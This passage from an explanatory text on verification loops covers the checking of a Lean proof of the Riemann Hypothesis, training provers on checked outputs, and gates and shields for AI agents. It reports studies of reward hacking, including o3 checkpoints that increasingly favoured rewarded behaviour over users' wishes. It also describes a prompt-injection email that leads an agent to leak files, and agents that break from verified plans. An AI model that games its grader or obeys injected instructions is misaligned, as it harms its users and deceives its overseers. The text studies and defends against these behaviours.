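In words, every zero of $\zeta$ has real part one half, apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers. The condition $s\ne1$ is there because $\zeta$ has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, so nobody had to read thousands of new lines to find out what Alpöge had proved.

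Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks on the first day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) covers Alpöge's five main theorems, which include the same result for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile every file | no errors |
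| about 18:17 | Send every file through Lean's kernel again | all accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the exported proof with nanoda | accepted, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | Check the exported proof with con-leche | accepted, after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Compare the theorems with a challenge file, using con-leche | all five match |
| about 21:55 | Check every compiled file with lean4lean | all accepted, five after a rerun with a higher step limit |

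The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The later checks mattered because Alpöge's files used Lean 4.33.1, which had put check marks beside Trail of Bits' nonsensical proof, so successfully compiling them in that version wasn't enough for a result this important.

Sutherland also tried the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0. Both declined to check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. The successful con-leche run used a newer version that did. A loop should record a declined check as "unknown", since the checker has found nothing wrong with the proof.

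When Sutherland last updated the record that evening, the official kernel was still working through the exported proof and a full comparator run was also unfinished. The next day, a joint statement certified that the theorem and its proof were correct. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the signatories answer four questions that Buzzard had set out on Xena eight days before the announcement:

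- Is the formal statement right? It is Mathlib's own definition.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
- Does it prove that statement? The community wrote a separate file containing only the statement and Mathlib, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- Is the proof valid? The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the export, which couldn't run malicious code.

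Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check, starting from Alpöge's original files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this included searching the source code for hidden assumptions. The compilation, the axiom list, the official kernel and nanoda all gave the same results as at MIT.

Claude's role in the checking is a reasonable concern because it helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. If every piece of evidence had come through Claude, a shared mistake or a deliberate deception could have affected all of it. But people wrote the official kernel and nanoda before the proof existed, and dozens of others compiled the code. Sutherland also published the exported proof with digital fingerprints, so others can detect any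 changes. Anyone with about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can repeat the check.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it after five hours. Comparator's sandbox could not run on the Waterloo computers, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

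Understanding the proof is taking longer. RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about prime numbers and the analysis that derives the hypothesis from it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, was still a draft on 22 November. It reduced the main inequality to thirteen simpler claims but didn't prove any of them outright, so readers who wanted the whole argument still had to read the Lean code.

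## Training a model on its own checked outputs

Every run of the loop produces candidates that a checker has accepted, and a builder can use them to train the proposer. Training makes a mistake in the checker more serious, because the mistake not only lets through a bad result but can also teach the model to produce more like it.

The training algorithm has four steps:

1. Give the model a set of problems and sample several candidates for each.
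2. Run the checker on every candidate.
3. Train the model so that candidates like the ones that passed become more likely.
4. Drop the problems it now always solves, add harder ones, and repeat.

Builders usually carry out step 3 in one of two ways. In *expert iteration*, they add the passing candidates to a training set and train the model to reproduce them. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) traces this to methods such as STaR (2022), which keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and retrains the original model on it in every round. In *reinforcement learning*, each candidate earns a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training adjusts the model to earn more. A popular version called GRPO samples a group of candidates for one problem and scores each by

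$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the candidate's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes candidates with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight candidates pass, each pass scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model often has the most to learn from these problems. Step 4 therefore has to supply problems that the model solves some of the time.

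With a checker, a model can also create its own training data. For example, it can write a short program and set the task of predicting the output, and running the program gives the answer. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a loop in which a model proposes its own tasks and a program interpreter supplies the answers. Training on a growing pool of such tasks roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a new exam.

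The training answers have to be right. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples from 128 puzzles about lists. It then scored 40% on 60 new puzzles. A model trained with corrupted answers scored only 6%, so practice with the format explains little of the gain.

### How AlphaProof learned from 80 million problems

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), set the pattern for much of the later work. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it was built. A network with 3 billion parameters reads an unfinished Lean proof, suggests next steps, and estimates how many steps remain. Both outputs guide a tree search. Before reinforcement learning, the network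 trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib.

People had formalised far too few problems for the next stage, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean. It produced several versions of each, about 80 million statements in all. In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, only 60% of the translations were right. Such errors would be serious in a specification but matter much less in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the attempt.

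A scheduling program chose the problems and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each one. It gave priority to new problems and ones that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after failures. Proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted became training data, and the system discarded failed attempts. To keep the model from learning only from its own outputs, 10% of the training data came from Mathlib. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and translating the problems took about 100,000 more.

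For especially hard problems, AlphaProof trains again on a single theorem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of it. If the theorem is about every positive whole number, for example, a variant might cover only even numbers, make a more general claim, or state a lemma that could help. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original theorem together, using the same reinforcement learning as before. By proving easier variants, the copy can learn steps needed to prove the original.

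| Average computing per problem | Past IMO problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. The last row uses a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search, so the gain isn't due only to a better method. Extending the search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added about 11 percentage points. If that rate held, another thousandfold increase would add 12 to 14 points, compared with the 15 to 17 that training on variants added. Gains from search may well level off before then, which would favour training, but the table can't show whether they do.

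At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of possible answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, but neither of the combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

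### Turning subgoals into training problems

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) made practice problems by splitting theorems that were too hard. Suppose the theorem is that 6 divides $n^3-n$ for every whole number $n$. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, writes an outline in Lean, whose steps might be that 2 divides $n^3-n$, that 3 divides it, and that 6 therefore does too. Each subgoal initially has `sorry` in place of its proof.

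A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove the subgoals. If it proves them all, the proofs combine into a complete proof of a theorem that it couldn't prove in one go. Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of these complete proofs, added the reasoning behind the outlines, and used them to start training a much larger model.

The subgoals are themselves useful training problems. The researchers used each one both alone and with the earlier subgoals as assumptions. Proving that 6 divides $n^3-n$ is much easier for a model that may assume 2 and 3 divide it, so the version with assumptions gives a weak prover some successes to learn from.

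In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted 32 proofs for each of 256 problems per round and received a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted. At first, Ren and colleagues also penalised proofs that left out lemmas from the outline. The finished model solved 82.4% of a set of high-school competition problems within 32 tries and 88.9% within 8,192. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition.

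Formal provers have since improved greatly. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system that proves theorems lemma by lemma, using a model trained with reinforcement learning to write the proof outlines. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company's system had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench by August 2026. Each problem took an average of six hours and cost about $74 on average, and the most expensive cost $1,469.

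General-purpose models can now do this kind of work too. By late October, four had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), including Claude Sonnet 5.5, at an average cost of 56 cents per problem. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level and gives models up to 40 turns with search and coding tools. Axiom's prover leads Lean's leaderboard of harder theorems with 264 solved, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from training on checked proofs, because the systems also have better underlying models, search and tools.

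### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If the tries are independent, this is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over all the problems, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one try.

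Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of tries and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success on A to 90% but lowers its success on B to zero.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 58% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one try, but the original is better with seven or more. This matters for a loop with a sound checker, because the loop can try 256 times and keep whatever passes, so pass@256 is the share of problems it will solve. In this example, the loop needs fewer tries on A after training but can no longer solve B.

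Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 hard problems that it had rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions already within its reach, while learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

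Other researchers replied that training hadn't gone on long enough. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which longer training expanded the set of problems a model could solve, especially where the model had started weak.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) found weaknesses in the earlier measurements. Original models tend to write longer answers than their trained versions, so a length limit cuts off more of their answers. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one original model's answers, compared with 12% for its trained version. The tests also often had too few problems to rule out chance. Yang tested nine public models under the usual limits and found no reliable crossover in any of them after correcting for the number of comparisons.

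Some crossovers still appeared with better measurement. On 1,060 new problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL from the study of longer training, fell behind the original between about 10 and 60 tries. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. Yang also trained a small model in four ways with GRPO and tested each version with up to 4,096 tries. All four fell behind the original at around 200 tries and stayed behind. A version that learned by imitating solutions stayed ahead of the original throughout.

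Yang found that the effect varies greatly between problems. The original model solved each of two olympiad-style problems in 14 of 128 tries. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times out of 128 and never solved the other. Most hard problems became easier, but on 2–3% of the problems that the original could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution.

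### When training does extend a model's reach

In some experiments, the trained model solves more problems than the model it started from, even when both get many tries. *AuXSpec* used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes program specifications. With 256 tries per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved.

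The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what the model learned beforehand. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it mostly improved pass@1 when the model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions. When applied straight after general pretraining, it also raised pass@32. But 32 tries are too few to rule out a later crossover like the ones Yang saw at around 200 tries.

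Longer training can also make a model worse at some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others as training continued. The risk seems highest for problems that the model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems and training freely on the rest.

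A few solutions from a teacher can also help overcome the all-fail problem. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Part of this gain comes from the teacher, so it isn't evidence that a model can learn to solve harder problems from its own checked outputs alone.

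*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some loss is unavoidable. It models training as a shift between strategies that the AI uses on many problems. Once strategies have become specialised, the AI can use one strategy more only by using another less, so any gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of success on some problem. The loss may be too small to matter, as the *AuXSpec* results suggest.

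The evidence doesn't support a general rule that training only improves the odds of solving problems the model could already solve, or that it reliably adds new abilities. A builder should compare the models before and after training on each problem, with as many tries as the real loop will allow. Keeping the old model can also help, because in the example with problems A and B, running both models for 128 tries each would almost certainly solve A and would solve B about 92% of the time.

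### Training compared with checking and retrying

Schwoebel and colleagues used two open-weight models to examine whether training is worth the trouble when the loop could simply retry. Each model wrote solutions to 80 Python problems and was then trained on the solutions that passed the tests. The researchers tested the models on 40 other problems, first with one try per problem and then with up to five retries after a failure.

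| Model | Before training | After training | After training, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 50% | 65% |

Training helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one, while retrying helped both. But each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so training changed each score by two or three problems, which could be due to chance. Retrying couldn't have lowered the score, because the same tests decided when to retry and whether the final answer counted. The experiment didn't test the original models with retries, so it can't show whether training added anything once retries were available.

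Even the better trained model failed on 15% of problems at the first try, which illustrates why training shouldn't replace the checker. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) trains models to repair plans. It uses training only to help more candidates pass on the first attempt, and the same verifier still decides which ones pass.

Feedback from a second model can make training more effective. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observed that a model often misses an error in its own solution but can find it when shown a correct one. They had a model comment on flawed attempts with the correct solutions in view, then trained a copy to give similar comments without seeing the solutions. With this copy as the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model's success on very hard science questions rose from 1.5% to 21%.

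The researchers then used the verifier to train the model that writes the solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving this model, even when run for longer. After the model practiced revising its work in response to the verifier's comments, its first attempts at hard mathematics problems, before any comments, were right 47.7% of the time, up from 36.7%. So a plateau in ordinary training doesn't necessarily mean the model has reached its limit.

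Most of this gain came from practice in revising. Across the hard and hardest problems together, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the model commented on its own work. The verifier is a language model and can be wrong. A bad comment could waste an attempt, but it couldn't earn a reward for a wrong answer, because the reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the known one. A builder with a reliable checker can use the same arrangement, with a language model giving advice and the checker's result determining the reward.

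### Models trained to prove their own answers

A *self-proving* model learns to convince a fixed verifier that each of its answers is correct. Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42. The model answers 6 and adds the equation

$$3\times30-2\times42=6.$$

The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 couldn't supply a matching equation, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

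*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the two requirements in the work of Amit and colleagues, who proposed these models. The verifier must be sound, as in any loop of this kind, while the model only has to succeed on average, over some distribution $D$ of questions. We can write its success rate as

$$\beta=\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[\text{the verifier accepts the model's answer to }x\bigr].$$

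Training raises $\beta$ and leaves the verifier unchanged. $\beta$ could be 99% on familiar questions and fall to 10% on unfamiliar ones. The user would then get far fewer accepted answers, but could trust each one as much as before. A model without a verifier that is 99% accurate on familiar questions may give wrong answers on unfamiliar ones that look just like its right answers.

The verifier may also send the model a series of queries instead of checking one written proof. In many such systems the queries are random, and a false answer has a small chance of being accepted. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers. Training the verifier as well could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a checker, but a learned verifier isn't automatically guaranteed to be sound.

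### Learning to please the grader

Training a model on its accepted outputs rewards whatever passes the check, including *reward hacking*, which means passing in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Suppose a model solves 10% of its programming tasks properly and passes another 2% by exploiting a gap in the tests. Both kinds of solution go into the training data, so one in six examples is an exploit. As with any imperfect checker, that share grows as proper solutions become rarer, so moving to harder problems can make the training data worse.

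There is evidence that a model can learn something more general than particular exploits. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the rewarded behaviour more often. This suggests that the training made the model more inclined to do whatever earns a reward, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

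*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how such traits spread. A strategy that works in every training environment gains more than a trick that works in only one, because the trick earns nothing in the others. Seeking reward is one such general strategy, and the framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours reward-seeking. This is awkward for builders, who usually rely on varied problems to make a model's skills general.

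A proof assistant should give a model fewer chances to learn reward hacking than unit tests do, since a program can pass every test by handling only the tested inputs. If the model can't change the theorem's statement and the checker is sound, an invalid proof earns no reward. AlphaProof's training environment rejects any step that uses `sorry`, and the team rechecks every finished proof with the standard Lean program and inspects its axioms.

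These precautions matter because a formal checker is easy to misuse. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reports an experiment in which the software recorded 3,197 Lean proofs as passing. The researchers rechecked them and found that 224 had failed, all with Lean's warning about `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. If those records had been used as rewards, the model would have learned that it could get rewarded for leaving a proof unfinished.

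Partial credit creates a similar problem. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained to write Dafny programs raised its average reward on held-out tasks from 0.022 to 0.581. But it also earned some reward for programs that compiled without passing verification, so the rise doesn't show how many more of its programs passed. Builders often need partial credit to get a weak model started. They should track the share of programs that pass verification separately, and reduce the partial reward once enough of them do.

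A reliable checker also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well elsewhere. A model may learn to seek rewards on tasks with weak graders and then look for gaps in a formal specification or bugs in the proof checker's kernel. The o3 experiment can't show whether formal checkers reduce this tendency, because it followed a single training run. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, rewarding one for passing unit tests and the other for complete proofs. They could then give both copies new tasks with an easily fooled grader and count how often each fools it.

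## Deciding what a passed check permits

People still have to decide what to do with a candidate after it passes a check. For example, the proof of a sorting routine is the same whether the routine goes into a private script or a pacemaker. People should write the rule for that decision before the loop runs, because it is tempting to find a use for anything that has just passed.

### A rule for each verdict

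The decision rule needs an entry for each verdict. "Unknown" covers every run without a definite answer, including timeouts, crashes, missing data and checks that the tool skips.

| Verdict | What the loop does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | allows only the uses that the rule lists for this checker and specification | the specification, the checker's version and any bounds on the search |
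| Fail | refuses, returns the counterexample and lets the proposer try again, up to a limit | the counterexample |
| Unknown | refuses for now, then tries a stronger checker, asks for the missing evidence or holds the case for a person | the reason there was no answer |

What a pass allows should depend on how strong the check is and how much harm a mistake could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether people can undo them and how much damage they could cause. It first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends everything else to a person. The order matters because if "emails to the auditor are fine" came before "never send private files outside the company", the agent could send the auditor anything.

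The loop also needs rules for ending. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 public loop designs for coding agents and found that 37 named their possible end states, such as success, blocked, or out of budget. Macedo's most important condition is that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success.

### Why "unknown" has to mean no

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the basic reason for refusing when in doubt. After a wrong refusal, the agent can try something else, but a wrong action may be impossible to undo. Suppose that allowing an action gains $g$ if it is harmless and loses $L$ if it is harmful, and that a share $q$ of the "unknown" actions are harmful. Allowing them pays only if

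$$(1-q)\,g > q\,L.$$

At $q=1\%$, the loss would have to be less than 99 times the gain. The gain from sending a routine email a few minutes sooner is very small, and the loss from leaking the company's payroll could easily be thousands of times as large.

An attacker can also change $q$. If the gate allows actions for which the checker returns "unknown", the attacker only has to make the checker time out, for example by hiding a private file in an enormous archive.

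Refusing also blocks useful work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured this effect in an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Without a gate, the agent completed 87% of its legitimate tasks but carried out forbidden actions in 43% of the runs that contained an attack. With a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, these figures fell to 83% and 5%. When the gate had only part of the activity log, completion of legitimate tasks fell to 77%. Better logging would recover some of the lost work without loosening the rule.

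Refusing an action can also cause harm. If an agent proposes closing a valve on a leaking gas pipe, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. In such cases, if the check returns "unknown", the system should default to a fallback action that people have already judged safe.

### An email agent that must not leak private files

*Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer's 2025 proposal in the magazine ACM Queue, describes an agent that a user asks to fetch and summarise some emails. One email contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address without telling the user. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so it follows the instruction. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*.

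A *gate* is a program between an agent and its tools that checks each action before it happens. Suppose a company forbids any private file, or anything made from one, from leaving the company. A malicious email has led the agent to copy part of payroll.xlsx into report.csv, and the agent now asks to send report.csv to the company's outside auditor.

1. The gate intercepts the request before it reaches the mail server. It reads the actual recipient and attachment, and ignores the agent's description of them.
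2. It finds that the recipient's address is outside the company.
3. It looks up report.csv in a log of file operations, which shows that the data came from payroll.xlsx, a private file.
4. It returns a fail. If the log had no entry for report.csv, the verdict would be "unknown", and if all the data came from public files, it would be a pass.
5. It refuses to send the message and tells the agent which rule the message broke, so that the agent can write one without the attachment.

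After a pass, the gate must send exactly the message it checked. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment, the gate has to check again.

The log is essential because the request itself looks normal. The auditor is an approved contact and the file name is ordinary. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 69, but only 16 without its record of those steps. The monitor treats a new file as possibly containing data from every file that went into it. In the email example, this rule would also block a file that contained only the total payroll, unless someone wrote an exception for totals.

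A proof can also show that a rule works over any sequence of actions. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that proves this in Lean, by induction on the length of the sequence. For the email agent, the invariant could be "everything that contains private data has a private label". This is true at the start if people have labelled the files correctly, and it stays true if every copy inherits the label. Since the gate never sends labelled data outside, no sequence of actions can leak it.

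The proof fails if the agent can read payroll.xlsx and type the figures into the body of an email, because the typed text has no label. So once the agent reads labelled data, the label has to apply to its context and to everything it writes afterwards. A stricter policy, which *Tether* uses as an example, keeps secret data out of the agent's context.

### Checking the whole plan before the first step

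A gate that checks one action at a time can stop an agent halfway through a task. For example, it might let the agent cancel a customer's flight and then block the refund. Meijer proposes that the agent write out its whole plan and that a checker prove it safe before any step runs. For the email agent, the checker checks whether the contents of fetched emails could end up in a message to an outside address. Because the agent fixes the plan before it reads any emails, an instruction hidden in one of them can't add a step.

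The specification still has to be right. In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the specification requires only that these two files be gone. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. The remedy is to add a *frame condition*, a requirement that everything else stay unchanged. Meijer offers no measurements, and accepts that some checks must still happen while the plan runs.

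*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of this kind on 207 tasks, such as changing airline bookings and handling retail orders. An AI model writes a plan, and Dafny tries to prove that the plan follows the company's rules. If the proof is still incomplete after eight retries, the system uses the plan with the most rules proved and warns the agent about the unproved ones. A monitor also checks every action against all the rules, so an incomplete proof doesn't let a forbidden action through.

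The monitor was necessary even when the proofs succeeded, because the agent didn't always follow its plan. In one test on 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 12 times with verified plans but no monitor. With the monitor, it had no violations in any of the tests. This is expected, because the monitor blocks anything that breaks the rules used for scoring. The result doesn't show that those rules were complete.

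Planning helped the agent complete tasks despite blocked actions, because after a refusal it could consult the plan for another way to finish. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Soteria cost two to seven times as much per task on these tasks as running the agent without a gate.

### VeriGuard

VeriGuard, a system from Google, uses AI to write the gate itself. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe how it works:

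1. A language model turns a written rule into a Python function that allows or refuses an action. It also writes formal conditions that the function must satisfy.
2. The system looks for ambiguities, such as whether a contractor counts as part of the company. The user resolves them, or the system chooses the most plausible reading.
3. It generates tests and repairs the function until they pass.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions. Any errors go back to the model.
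5. Once the agent is running, the function checks each action before it happens.

The researchers tested VeriGuard on a benchmark with four kinds of attack, including instructions hidden in a tool's output and false entries in the agent's memory. They also compared several ways to respond to a violation. The table gives the results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 61.7% of its tasks when nobody attacked it.

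| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the tool call that broke the rule | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

When a check fails, a good rule is therefore to block as little as possible and tell the agent why. The explanation is not a sufficient defence by itself, because the agent sometimes goes ahead anyway.

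The formal proof's contribution is less clear. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action, also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof might help against attacks outside the benchmark, but these tests can't show whether it does.

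The proof also doesn't cover the facts that a language model supplies to the verified function while the agent is running. In the email example, the model might have to determine whether report.csv contains private data, and if it wrongly answers no, the function will let the agent send the file. Builders should take such facts from logs whenever they can. Miculicich and colleagues also warn that users need to review the formal conditions, because a language model wrote them.

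A gate that catches every violation can still block actions it should allow. On a second benchmark, which covers what different users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4.1 caught every violation, but about 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

### Shields and backup controllers

A control system needs a safe action ready at every moment, because a moving vehicle can't wait for review the way an email can.

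Suppose a cart must never pass the 10-metre mark on a track. Each second, a neural network raises the cart's speed by 1 metre per second, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone, and the cart then moves at the new speed for one second. A simple backup controller does nothing but brake. If the cart's speed is $v$, braking takes it another $(v-1)+(v-2)+\cdots+1=v(v-1)/2$ metres before it stops. A cart at position $x$ can therefore stop in time if

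$$x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}\le 10.$$

At $x=4$ and $v=3$, the network proposes to speed up, which would take the cart to 8 metres at a speed of 4. That is still short of the mark, but the cart would need another 6 metres to stop and would end up at 14. A monitor that checked only the next position would detect the danger too late.

A *shield* replaces the unsafe action with a safe one and leaves the network in control. Here it could keep the speed at 3, which would take the cart to 7 metres with exactly enough room to stop. In a *Simplex architecture*, a monitor instead hands control to the backup controller, which brakes and brings the cart to rest at 7 metres. The backup stays in control until the conditions for handing control back are met.

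To prove that the cart never passes the mark, we need to show that the inequality always holds. Braking changes the position to $x+v-1$ and the speed to $v-1$, and

$$(x+v-1)+\frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2}=x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

so the left side of the inequality stays the same. If the inequality holds now, braking will preserve it, and the monitor allows any other action only if that action preserves it too. A cart that starts within the limit therefore stays within it forever, whatever the network proposes. Nobody has to prove anything about the network, just as nobody has to trust the proposer when a checker is sound.

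The proof doesn't guarantee that the cart gets anywhere. A network that always proposes unsafe actions could leave it standing still. The proof also assumes that the brakes work, that the sensors are accurate and that the monitor finishes its calculation every second. If the position reading could be wrong by half a metre, the monitor would have to use a limit of 9.5 metres. If the calculation doesn't finish in time, the verdict is "unknown" and the cart should brake. The backup is much harder to design for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

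If the track is icy, the brakes may be too weak to stop the cart in time. As with the spring, the system should monitor the friction and raise the alarm early enough for the backup to work.

### What people still decide

People have to decide when to change the boundary. For example, if the company hires an outside payroll firm, the email gate will block messages that it should now allow. The agent must not be able to edit the rule. Whoever has the authority to set the specification should approve the change, and engineers should then rerun the known good and bad cases.

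People also decide the cases that the checker can't. Their approval is just a guess unless they can get information the checker didn't have, for example by asking a colleague where the data in report.csv came from.

Another decision is whether to release a result. A program that breaks into a computer passes its check when the attack works, but the check doesn't determine who should have the program. A company might use a loop to look for attacks on its own software but require a person's approval before sharing any of them outside the company.

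Finally, the decision rule should list the conditions for stopping the loop, such as a spending limit or a long run of failures, and name a person who can stop it at any time. The stop control must work without the agent's cooperation.

Of the fifty loops that Macedo examined, 35 relied mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules, 11 on a language model's judgement, and only one on a human checkpoint. Eighteen of the loops included human approval somewhere, mostly before destructive or financial actions or changes to live systems. These are sensible places for it, but the figures only describe how people designed the loops, so they don't show how carefully anyone reviews the requests.

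In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers do much of their oversight before the final review, by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and watching it work. Some cope with code that is hard to review by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

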